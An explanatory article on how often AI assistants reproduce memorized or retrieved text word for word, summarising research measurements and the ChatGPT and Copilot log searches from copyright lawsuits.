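# When users cannot tell whether an AI assistant's text is memorized or newly written

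## Why copied and new text look the same

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generate their answers with a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of writing (its training corpus) to predict how text continues. Most of the text a model produces is a new arrangement of words, but models also reproduce passages from the training corpus exactly or almost exactly, sometimes in response to ordinary requests. Both kinds of text appear in one continuous answer, and nothing marks where the copied wording starts or stops.

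In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave popular assistants a range of everyday writing tasks. One prompt read "Write a tutorial about setting up an Nginx server" (Nginx is a program that delivers web pages). Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku wrote a tutorial with a configuration file, 1,024 consecutive characters of which already existed online. The matching text included the settings, the section headings, optional lines that an earlier author had switched off, and a remark explaining why an outdated security protocol was missing. Someone following the tutorial would have had no reason to suspect that this text was copied. The researchers found the match by searching a very large collection of web text for identical strings.

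Copying probably did no harm in that case, since a standard configuration file is useful because it is standard. Another result from the same study is more concerning. When asked for an encyclopedia article about black holes, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of Wikipedia's article on the subject. Matches that long were rare, but a student who handed in that answer would have unknowingly submitted other people's writing.

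### One process for both kinds of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, learned in training, that determine how likely each token is to follow a given stretch of text. During training, a program has the model predict each next token in passages from the corpus, then adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. When a user asks a question, the model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

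In their copyright essay *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) illustrate a single step with the words "once upon a". Suppose the corpus holds many fairy tales and the model gives "time" a 95% probability of coming next. Some of the remaining 5% may go to "midnight", because Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" begins that way. If the model samples "midnight", the text so far matches the poem, and the next step will favour "dreary". The output may then continue through Poe's stanza or become text nobody has written before. Either way, the model repeats the same calculation that would have produced a fairy tale, and it never opens a file to copy from.

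A model doesn't store documents the way a computer's storage does, with each in its own place and a list of where everything is. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that one weight may contribute to a great many unrelated things, and that training builds no index connecting a passage to a location. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the contents of the weights as statistical relationships learned from the training data, which for a memorized work are strong enough for the model to generate it. The model therefore generates each token with a probability but no record of whose sentence it might belong to.

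### The arithmetic of a memorized passage

The difference between a memorized passage and a new one does exist, in those probabilities. The chance that a model produces one particular passage is the product of the chances of its tokens, each calculated given everything before it:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

Researchers usually work with passages of 50 tokens, roughly 25 words of English. This is the shortest output the field tends to accept as evidence of memorization, according to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model produces the whole passage with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, the probability falls to about 0.005, or one time in 200. At 0.5 per token, it is effectively zero, at about 9 in 10¹⁶.

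Gaps of this size occur in real models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated such probabilities throughout individual books. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, about 43% of the first Harry Potter book lies in 50-token passages that the model would reproduce word for word at least half the time, given the text just before them. For a 2025 novel published after the model's training data ended, the likeliest of about 62,000 passages had roughly one chance in 10 quadrillion, leaving aside the copyright notice and some popular quotations. That is slightly under 0.5 per token, so the worked example above is close to what a model does with prose that was not in its training data.

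A new passage may be just as improbable, taken by itself. At each step the model has several reasonable ways to continue, so the result is one of an immense number of passages it could have written. When the model reproduces a memorized passage, it has almost no likely alternatives. But the reader sees only the text the model produced, not the alternatives, so a fluent memorized sentence reads like a fluent new one.

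Displaying the assistant's probabilities would help somewhat, but a high probability is only a clue that text is memorized. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested models on passages from The Pile, a training corpus. They gave the same test to GPT-2, an older model trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a similarly sized model trained on The Pile. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, which any competent model can continue without having seen the original. Someone has to compare the output with the training corpus to tell whether it is memorized or just predictable.

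### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish what a model contains from what it outputs. They say a model has *memorized* a piece of training data when an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. *Extraction* is when a user deliberately gets the model to generate such a copy. *Regurgitation* is when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended, so it includes extraction. The Nginx request produced regurgitated text even though the prompt asked only for a tutorial.

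Papers use these terms differently. Aerni and colleagues reserve "regurgitation" for text that someone has extracted on purpose, and use "non-adversarial reproduction" when nobody was trying to extract it. A plainer name for the second case is ordinary-use reproduction. "Memorization" can mislead because it suggests a person deliberately learning something by heart. Lemley and Cooper call the word unfortunate and stress that they use it as a technical term, not as a comparison to human memory.

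A model memorizes text during training, before anyone uses it, and may never regurgitate that text. Because the software draws tokens at random, the model may also regurgitate a passage in one answer and not in the next. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B receives the opening of a sentence about the "careless people" Tom and Daisy, it returns Fitzgerald's exact continuation about one time in seven. A user who repeats a question and gets different wording has therefore learned very little about whether the first answer was a copy.

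AI companies have often responded to claims of copying by saying that weights hold only statistical patterns. Cooper and Grimmelmann agree that weights hold patterns, but not that they therefore contain no copies. A pattern can be very general, such as the width in pixels of a frame of high-resolution video, or very specific, such as the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" near the start of a particular Douglas Adams novel. A model that has learned enough of these specific patterns has learned the novel. This seems right, and it explains why the argument over whether models "store text" or "learn patterns" makes no progress, since a memorized passage is a learned pattern with all its detail intact. Courts have not yet settled whether models legally contain copies. Lemley and Cooper describe a German court's finding in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, and a British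 court's finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's photographs.

Researchers have recovered long stretches of some books from models, and they find more memorization when they also count near-verbatim passages, which match the source except for small changes. A 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But a model with a low average can still have memorized a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter almost entirely, though its average across the whole collection of books was only about 0.6% of passages.

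Counting near-verbatim copies also makes a large difference. Cooper and colleagues tested the model OLMo 2 32B on text from Wikipedia and counted 1.42% of passages as memorized when they required an exact match and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. For the Gatsby sentence, the model's most likely continuation differs from Fitzgerald's only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so an exact-match test does not count it. Counting that version and one other close variant along with the exact one raises the chance of a recognisable copy from 14% to 36%.

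### Why some passages stick

Three things make reproduction more likely: repetition in the corpus, the size of the model, and the amount of matching text already in front of it. The classic measurements are those of Carlini and colleagues, who worked in 2022 with models of up to 6 billion weights, tiny by present standards. Their percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, so they show how memorization grows and say little about how much of a corpus a model holds. (For the largest of those models the estimate was at least 1%.)

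Repetition has the most intuitive effect on memorization. Models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times in the corpus, and the rate rose steadily with the number of occurrences, up to several hundred. This is why models so readily reproduce licences, famous speeches and default configuration files, and why developers remove duplicates before training. However, the researchers still found some memorization of text repeated just a few times.

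Larger models memorized more on average. Within one family, a tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that the model reproduced word for word. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not improve in the same way on text from outside their own corpus, so better general prediction cannot account for the increase. Individual works can be exceptions. The 2025 study of books measured how much of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* each model would complete at least half the time, and the amount was slightly higher for Pythia 12B than for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, although both were below 1%.

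Some memorized text appears only when the prompt includes enough of the original text around it. The 6-billion-weight model reproduced the next 50 tokens for 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of the original, and for 65% when given 450. A writer who pastes in half of an existing article and asks for the rest gives the model this kind of context.

A short, original request can also lead to copied text. The Nginx prompt was nine words long and contained none of the file. This is probably because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output. Once it has produced the opening lines of a well-known file, those lines become matching context, which grows with each copied line. The model can therefore become very likely to continue a passage it was unlikely to start.

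### From stock phrase to whole page

Sentences range from memorized to new, and most of the interesting cases fall in between. At the memorized end are things a model must retain to be useful at all, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, or common phrases like "to the best of my understanding". Nobody owns these or would expect a source for them.

Once strings get a little longer, their length stops being a reliable guide to whether they were memorized. Aerni and colleagues looked at strings of at least 50 characters from assistants' output that exactly matched text online. One was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", from Llama 3.1 8B, which two people could easily write independently. Another, from Claude 3 Opus, was "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which the researchers found on only a handful of web pages. The two strings are about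 the same length, but only the second looks like it came from a particular document, and even that one would seem unremarkable to someone reading it in the middle of a paragraph.

Copied snippets tend to be more predictable than new ones, but the difference is not enough to identify whether a single sentence was copied. The researchers also compared the strings' perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Strings with a match online had a median perplexity of about 282, compared with about 370 for strings of the same length without a match.

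Some answers in the study consisted almost entirely of long snippets that the model had stitched together from different sources. The combination may well be new even though hardly any of the sentences are. Anyone who checked such an answer against one suspected source would find a partial match and might conclude that the rest was original.

At the far end of the scale are continuous passages like the one on black holes, or the 833 characters about water that Gemini 1.5 Pro produced when the researchers asked for an encyclopedia article. These are clearly copied, because nobody writes a thousand consecutive characters of an existing encyclopedia by chance. The middle of the scale is less clear. Aerni and colleagues call the line between common language and problematic regurgitation "fuzzy and subjective", and their examples there support that description.

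### Text copied from a retrieved page

Copied wording can come from retrieved documents as well as from the model's weights. In many assistants, software fetches documents, often from the web, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then reproduce sentences from those documents, even if they were never in its training data.

Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and asked it to repeat the text. They then did the same with a parody they had made up about spices and a diner, and ChatGPT repeated both equally well. The parody was almost certainly not in the training corpus, so the model must have copied it from the prompt. It could have copied the real monologue the same way, so repeating it does not show whether the model had memorized it. A retrieved article works like a very long prompt of this kind.

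Text that a model recalls from its weights looks the same on screen as text it takes from an open web page. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, cites the complaint that CNN filed in May 2026 against Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. According to the complaint, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser reproduced text from a paywalled article while the request to subscribe was visible on the same screen. A person reading that answer could not have told from the words which source the model had used.

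Copying from a retrieved page works differently from recalling memorized text. Retrieval doesn't depend on a large model or on repetition in the training data, so an assistant can reproduce an article word for word even if a single copy appeared an hour ago. The software can also link to the retrieved page, whereas text recalled from the model's weights comes with no document attached. One answer may contain a paragraph copied from a fetched page next to a paragraph recalled from training. A link beside either paragraph identifies a page the reader can visit, but it doesn't show whether the sentences next to it are the assistant's wording or the page's.

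## How much of an ordinary answer already exists elsewhere

Readers need a computer search to find which parts of an answer match existing text. Aerni and colleagues, who found the Nginx and black hole copies, made the most detailed measurement of this kind on popular assistants. On average, 7% to 15% of the text in a model's answers, depending on the model, was in strings that already existed word for word on the web. Some of this overlap may not be copying, since people also write phrases that someone else has written before. How much of it is copying is harder to determine and depends a lot on how long the matching strings are.

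### How the study measured overlap

Aerni and colleagues used 3,696 prompts across 15 tasks, none intended to draw out training text. The creative tasks included short stories, satire and travel blogs. The expository tasks included tutorials, encyclopedia articles, news reports and simple explanations, and the argumentative tasks included essays, reviews and application letters. Most of the prompts came from two Reddit forums or asked for reviews of well-known films and books, and the other eleven tasks had only 20 prompts each. The researchers sent the prompts to eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all released in 2024, and generally collected five answers to each.

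None of these companies discloses what its models were trained on, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of public web text instead. This collection contains no private sources and ends in March 2022, well before the models' training data does, so the search missed anything a model had copied from private sources or newer pages.

All writing shares short strings with the web, so the researchers counted only matches of at least 50 consecutive characters, or about eight or nine words. The overlap rate is the share of the answer that lies inside such matches:

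overlap rate = characters in matches of 50 or more ÷ all characters in the answer

Suppose a 2,000-character answer contains separate matches of 120, 60 and 60 characters. They total 240 characters, so the overlap rate is 12%. Another match of 45 characters would not raise the rate. A single copied passage of 240 characters would also give 12%, but most people would find that more worrying than a few stock phrases, so the researchers also reported the lengths of the matches.

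Some prompts contained well-known text, such as a quotation to discuss in an essay. A model that repeats the quotation may be copying it from the prompt, so the researchers subtracted the length of any overlap with the prompt from the length of the match. They also removed refusals.

### Reference articles overlap most

Google's Gemini models had the lowest average overlap, at around 7%, and Claude 3 Opus had the highest, at just over 15%. All the Claude and Llama models were above 10%. Overlap was almost the same whether the software drew tokens at random, as assistants normally do, or always took the most likely one.

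The type of writing affected overlap more than the choice of model did. Expository answers had three to ten times as much overlap as creative ones, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Half of the stories written for the Reddit prompts contained no match. Travel blogs were in between, with half of them above 5%.

The overall averages give each task equal weight within its type of writing, so 20 encyclopedia prompts count as much as 1,000 requests for simple explanations. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Overlap would be lower than the average for someone who uses an assistant mainly for fiction, and much higher for someone who asks for reference articles.

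To check whether their prompts had caused the result, Aerni and colleagues also analysed about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found similar overlap rates. These conversations involved even older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They included only the first exchange of each conversation, and only if it was in English and the reply had at least 500 characters.

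Almost every answer contained a match of 30 characters, about 2.5% contained one of 100, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The risk of a 1,000-character match is small for an individual user, but a service that wrote a million answers of this kind a day would include one in about 100 of them.

The researchers examined the longest match from each of nine models and found code from tutorials in six, even though none of the tasks involved programming. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 produced the same 699-character program, which opens a window with a "Hello World" button. Some of the code is boilerplate that programmers routinely reuse, but other examples included variable names and comments that two people would be unlikely to choose independently.

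Different companies' models can also reproduce the same prose. When the researchers asked for an encyclopedia article about black holes, OpenAI's o1-mini wrote 413 characters that already existed online. Much of this passage, including a comparison between a black hole and an ideal black body, also appears in the longer Wikipedia passage that Claude 3 Opus reproduced. Two students using competing assistants could therefore hand in some of the same sentences.

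### How much overlap to expect without copying

The researchers also measured overlap in 1,000 stories, 1,000 explanations and 4,388 film reviews that people had posted after the models' training data ended. The median overlap rate was zero for all three, so at least half of the human texts in each group had no 50-character match. The models' medians were as high as 7.5%.

The human film reviews nevertheless had an average overlap of more than 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarised. The researchers checked 135 reviews in which at least 80% of the text matched the web. Of these, 101 copied older reviews on the same site, IMDb, and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere. People therefore did the most extreme copying in the comparison, although the typical person copied less than the typical model.

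This comparison is convincing for stories and simple explanations, but it leaves out the tasks with the most overlap, because the study has no human-written encyclopedia articles or tutorials. Human overlap would probably be higher in that kind of writing than in forum posts, which are informal and often personal, because there are fewer ways to describe a standard procedure. The study doesn't show how much of the models' 27% this would account for.

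In a second comparison, the researchers asked for news articles about real events from before and after the models' training data ended. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The models can't have memorized coverage of the later events, so the overlap there must come from common news phrases and older articles. The difference is good evidence that models reproduce memorized coverage. It also suggests that a little under half of the overlap on earlier events depends on the model having seen the event in training, though this estimate is rough because each group had only 20 prompts.

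### Real quotations, wrong speakers

News articles contain quotations, and models reproduced some of these word for word but attributed them to the wrong speaker. In an example from Aerni and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about the founding of OpenAI and quoted Elon Musk as saying a sentence from the company's launch announcement. The same article quotes Sam Altman as saying that it is hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit the world. Another answer to the same prompt attributes almost the same remark to Greg Brockman. The wording came from the announcement, which was not a quotation from any of them.

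GPT-4 Turbo did correctly credit a National Weather Service post about Hurricane Harvey. But a user who searched for the words of the supposed Musk quotation would find them in a genuine document and might take that as confirmation that Musk said them, so checking a quotation requires confirming who said the words as well as that they exist.

### Asking for original text

The study also tested whether a system prompt, the text a developer gives the model before the user's request, could reduce overlap. One version was adapted from the general instructions Anthropic used for its Claude assistant. The other told the model to write something "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet", and explained that nobody should be able to find matches by searching for a few of its words.

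The instruction to be original cut average overlap from about 16% to about 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. The general assistant instructions had a smaller effect, and made no difference to matches longer than about 100 characters. The originality instruction reduced long matches, but Aerni and colleagues still found some copies of 600 to 700 characters with either prompt. A user who asks for original wording will probably get less overlap, but could still get a long copy.

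Some overlap with existing writing is normal in fluent English, and pushing a model away from familiar wording may also make its text worse. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), experts read texts closely and rated their creativity. Model-written text with more unusual word sequences often fitted its context less well.

### Checking against the actual training data

Aerni and colleagues had to use the web as a substitute for the models' training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, avoided this by testing three models whose training corpora are public. Comma was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on a mixture that was two-thirds Danish. OLMo 3 32B is over four times their size and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. The researchers checked every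 text the models produced against the relevant corpus, so any match they report is a string that occurs in the training data.

The researchers wanted to distinguish the text a model can reproduce when someone is trying to extract it from the text it reproduces when nobody is. They call the second the model's propensity. Each model received five kinds of input and wrote 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens for each kind. They counted the texts with a match of at least 50 tokens, a much stricter test than a match of 50 characters.

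| Input | What the model received | Texts with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Only the marker that opens a document | 1.9% to 41.4% |
| One word | That marker and a common word, such as "The" | 6.5% for DFM Decoder and 10.9% for Comma, on English text |
| Everyday sentence | A sentence written by volunteers for a public collection | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Related sentence | A sentence from an unseen source similar to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
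| Corpus prefix | The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |

The ranges cover four combinations of model and corpus, because the researchers checked DFM Decoder against both its English and its Danish training text.

Ordinary sentences led to far fewer long matches than the openings of training documents did. Sentences that resembled the training data led to more matches than everyday ones, but still far fewer than those openings. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers discarded every test sentence that already appeared in the model's corpus, which for OLMo 3 was 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences. Even a sentence made up as a simple language example may well already be in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

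To compare an ordinary input with a deliberate attempt at extraction, Barmina and colleagues calculate a propensity score:

propensity = rate with the ordinary input ÷ (rate with the ordinary input + rate with the corpus prefix)

A score of 0 means the model reproduced nothing with the ordinary input. A score of 0.5 means it reproduced equal amounts with the ordinary input and the input meant to extract text, and a higher score means it reproduced more with the ordinary input. OLMo 3 had long matches in 41.4% of its unprompted texts and in 9.0% of those that continued a corpus prefix, so its score is 41.4 ÷ (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. For the two kinds of sentence, scores across all the models ranged from 0.035 to 0.220.

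The score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model copies. A model that copies in 1% of texts under both conditions scores 0.5, and so does one that copies in 40% under both. The researchers therefore report the copying rates next to every score.

The high numbers for unprompted text are less alarming than they look because many of the matches are code or formulaic text. For Comma, about half of the matches the researchers inspected were licences and code, and many others were pages built from templates. For OLMo 3, 72 out of 100 were coding exercises or other code, while DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers. Without a prompt, a model tends to reproduce text from documents that appear many times in its corpus. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reports a related result for the small SmolLM models,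 using similarity of meaning instead of exact wording. Text they wrote without context was closer to their training data than text that continued an existing document.

Repetition doesn't fully explain the long matches. When Barmina and colleagues counted only strings that occur once in the corpus, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted texts still contained long matches, compared with 5.1% of the texts it generated after a corpus prefix.

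Models sometimes continued ordinary sentences with familiar material too. After a sentence from an academic paper, a model might produce an open-access licence notice, and some everyday sentences led to Bible passages. The chance of a long match rises if someone asks repeatedly. Across ten attempts, between 3.3% and 7.2% of everyday sentences produced at least one long match.

When models received the opening of a training document, they reproduced its next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a test for copying that checks only for the expected continuation would miss most of what these models reproduced.

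None of these inputs is a sample of what users ask, because people rarely send an assistant a blank prompt and usually want a response to a sentence, not a continuation of it. All three models are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Assistant training could make copying more or less common, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their results to assistants without further testing.

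Barmina and colleagues tested related sentences and corpus prefixes, but they leave for future work the prompts that fall between the two, which name a topic, a title or an author without quoting any of the text. The request for an encyclopedia article about black holes was a prompt of this kind. A request for a standard article on a standard topic points the model towards particular existing documents, so the low rates for everyday sentences are compatible with the higher overlap in the assistants' encyclopedia articles.

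A later test of a much smaller model found even less. *Mimir* (2026) describes a model with under 2 billion weights. Its developers tested it with a version of Barmina and colleagues' method, using 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish, and found only two matches of 50 tokens or more, both in English. This is encouraging for small models but is weak evidence about the biggest assistants.

### What a match proves

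Some of the 50-character matches that Aerni and colleagues counted as overlap are stock phrases. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote "The sun was setting, casting a warm orange glow", and Claude 3 Haiku wrote "The sun was setting, casting long shadows across".

Testing a model on text it has never seen is one way to estimate how often it matches existing text without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the model's training data ended and 5,000 from entries dated afterwards. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its continuation matched the original exactly.

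For the next 10 tokens, the model matched 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones. It couldn't have memorized the newer passages, so if a study tested only older ones, about a quarter of the matches would be ordinary prediction mistaken for memorization. For the next 50 tokens, the model matched 0.74% of the older passages and one of the 5,000 newer ones, and that one contained text from before the cutoff.

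This is a good reason for caution about the 7% to 15% figure. By Aerni and colleagues' conversion, 50 characters is 12 to 17 tokens, much closer to the length at which Cooper and colleagues found many false alarms than to the length at which they found almost none. Their false-alarm rate can't be applied directly here, because OLMo 2 had to produce one particular continuation, whereas an assistant's string counted as a match if it appeared anywhere in 10 terabytes of text. There were therefore many more ways to match by coincidence. A substantial part of the reported overlap is probably common phrasing, though the comparisons with human writing and later news events show that memorization also contributes.

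Longer matches are much stronger evidence of copying because each additional word makes coincidence much less likely. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, puts the usual 50-token minimum at about 37 words, though estimates of 25 words are also common because the conversion varies with the text and with how a model splits words. Cooper contrasts this with a five-word string, "two cups on the table", which a model could easily write without having memorized it. The thousand-character matches are therefore clearly copies, and a typical 50-character match is ambiguous.

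Barmina and colleagues had the same problem with short texts. On one measure, DFM Decoder appeared to copy more from its English corpus after everyday sentences than after corpus prefixes, with a propensity score of 0.606. The measure counted any text that occurred in full in the corpus, including many as short as "Thank you!". When Barmina and colleagues required 50 tokens, the score fell to zero.

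Even a long match doesn't show which document led the model to produce the text. In *OLMoTrace*, which describes a tool for tracing answers back to training text, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) caution that the documents the tool finds should not be treated as the cause of the model's output. If a licence appears on thousands of pages, for example, a search may return any of them.

### Paraphrases and borrowed ideas

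A search for exact strings can also miss borrowing. Changing one word in the middle of a 90-character copy leaves two strings, each under 50 characters, so the measured overlap falls to zero. A full paraphrase may leave no match, although a teacher or editor would often still consider it plagiarism.

An early study, *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2023), compared texts from OpenAI's GPT-2 with a public reconstruction of its training corpus. It looked for verbatim copies of at least 256 characters, for paraphrases, and for borrowed ideas, where one text condenses or expands the main content of another. Between 0.47% and 0.70% of the model's texts contained a verbatim copy, 0.16% to 0.32% a paraphrase, and 0.05% to 0.38% a borrowed idea, depending on how the software chose tokens.

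The results changed when the researchers trained GPT-2 further on scientific papers about COVID-19. With one method of choosing tokens, 0.46% of its texts contained verbatim copies from those papers, but 5.48% contained paraphrases and 4.85% contained borrowed ideas, so a search for exact wording would have missed most of the reuse.

These categories are harder to judge than verbatim copying. A manual check confirmed only 62% of the passages that the software had labelled as borrowed ideas. One of the paraphrases states that cardiovascular disease, diabetes and hypertension increase the risk of severe COVID-19. Many papers could report this finding, so it's unclear whose idea the model borrowed. But the matching training passage supports its claims with five references, and the model's version has none. Whether or not this counts as plagiarism, a reader who wanted to check the claim would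 be missing those references.

The study is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards and wrote these texts without any user request, as in the no-prompt test by Barmina and colleagues. *Beyond memorization*, Penn State's summary of the research, notes that the results apply only to GPT-2 and that testing other models this way requires access to their training data. The study's lasting contribution is showing that verbatim overlap is a poor measure of everything a reader might want credited.

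### Newer assistants

Nobody appears to have repeated Aerni and colleagues' measurement on the assistants of 2025 and 2026, so the figures of 7% to 15% describe models that most people no longer use. Newer assistants could overlap more with existing text, because larger models tend to memorize more, but they could overlap less if their developers have become better at removing repeated text from the training data or blocking copies. Assistants that search the web can also take wording from the pages they find, which a test of memorization alone would not cover.

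*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* reports a test of newer models in which ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 4o each rewrote a medical manuscript. In August 2025, the plagiarism checker iThenticate matched 26%, 19% and 14% of the text, respectively, to existing sources, excluding bibliographies, with no single source above 5%. Because the models were reworking existing papers, these percentages can't show how much memorized text appears in a normal answer.

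A new measurement would need the original prompts, current assistants with web search turned off, a newer collection of web text, and human-written encyclopedia articles and tutorials for comparison. The prompts would still only approximate what people really ask, a problem that court-ordered samples of chat logs partly avoid.

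## What millions of ChatGPT and Copilot conversations showed

Outsiders rarely see companies' records of conversations with AI assistants, but copyright lawsuits in New York have opened some of these records for ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Thirteen well-known authors, the Authors Guild and a group of news publishers led by The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using their work without permission. Experts for both sides searched millions of conversations to find out how often the assistants reproduce that work. They found passages from the plaintiffs' articles or books in about one in a million ChatGPT conversations, or fewer.

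The logs record what ordinary customers typed into a finished product with its safeguards running, so they are better evidence of everyday use than researchers' own prompts. But the conversations are confidential, so nobody outside the case can repeat the searches. Most of the publicly available numbers come from briefs OpenAI and Microsoft wrote to argue their side.

### How the conversations reached the experts

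Each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The publishers, called the News Plaintiffs (2026) in court papers, first asked OpenAI for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but later agreed to start with 20 million. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to hand these over.

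OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would disclose private information on a scale disproportionate to the needs of the case. Wang refused to reconsider. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, because the logs would contain no identifying details and a protective order covered them. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld her order in January 2026.

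According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample omits temporary chats, chats that users had deleted, and chats from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. It also ends in November 2024, so it can't show how often OpenAI's newer models copy.

### What the experts found in ChatGPT

OpenAI reported the results for news in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed against the publishers in September 2026. OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim passages, or 1.2 per million conversations. The longest verbatim passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words.

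OpenAI also gives the rates that the publishers' own experts found. The expert evidence for The New York Times and the Daily News group of papers put the rate at 1.1 per million conversations, almost the same as OpenAI's. The rates were 0.2 per million for Ziff Davis (which owns CNET), 0.08 for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.02 for The Intercept. The Intercept's rate is one conversation in 50 million, so its expert must have searched more than the sample of 20 million.

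OpenAI's books memorandum (2026), a second brief filed the same day against the authors, reports even fewer copies. OpenAI's expert searched the same 20 million conversations, which contained 95 million answers, for text from the 212 books in the authors' case and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. Together they total at most 573 words.

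One figure in the books brief looks wrong. OpenAI says that no passage amounted to more than 0.017% of the book it came from. For a 122-word passage, that would require a book of over 700,000 words, more than twice the length OpenAI gives for George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. A figure of 0.17% would fit a book of ordinary length. This doesn't affect the count of 14, but the briefs are advocates' summaries of reports that the public can't read in full.

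The authors' side searched more conversations and found a lower rate, which OpenAI reports as 31 passages in 108 million ChatGPT conversations, or about 0.3 per million. The samples overlapped and the methods differed, so the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 per million probably means little. It is more significant that experts for opposing sides all found tiny rates despite their opposite incentives.

OpenAI reports its counts without saying how long a passage had to be to qualify. A ten-word minimum would produce many more matches than a thirty-word minimum.

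### What they found in Copilot

Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a search by Shawn Shan, a computer scientist and expert for the authors. Shan examined 8.2 million Copilot conversations and found 24 responses that shared at least 30 words with one of the authors' books. He found no match for 202 of the 212 books.

According to Microsoft's figures, reported in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an expert for the publishers found that 59,545 of the 8.2 million Copilot records, or about one in 138, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' content. Another expert, working for the Center for Investigative Reporting, identified 51 instances of what Microsoft called "substantial overlap" with the center's reporting.

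| Who searched, and for what | Conversations | What counted | Found | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, news articles (OpenAI) | 20 million, ChatGPT | Verbatim passage, no minimum given | 24 passages | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's expert, 212 books (OpenAI) | 20 million, ChatGPT | Verbatim or near-verbatim passage, no minimum given | 14 passages | 0.7 |
| Authors' side, 212 books (OpenAI) | 108 million, ChatGPT | No minimum given | 31 passages | 0.3 |
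| Authors' expert, 212 books (Microsoft) | 8.2 million, Copilot | At least 30 matching words | 24 responses | 2.9 |
| Publishers' expert, news content (Abu-Fadel, from Microsoft's filing) | 8.2 million, Copilot | At least 16 matching words | 59,545 records | about 7,300 |

The two Copilot counts come from the same conversations but differ by a factor of about 2,500, partly because 16-word matches are much more common than 30-word ones. The news count also concerns text that Copilot had retrieved to help answer the question, known as "grounding", so the match didn't depend on memorization. Finally, there are far more articles than books to match. In the ChatGPT case alone, the publishers say the companies copied over 10 million articles.

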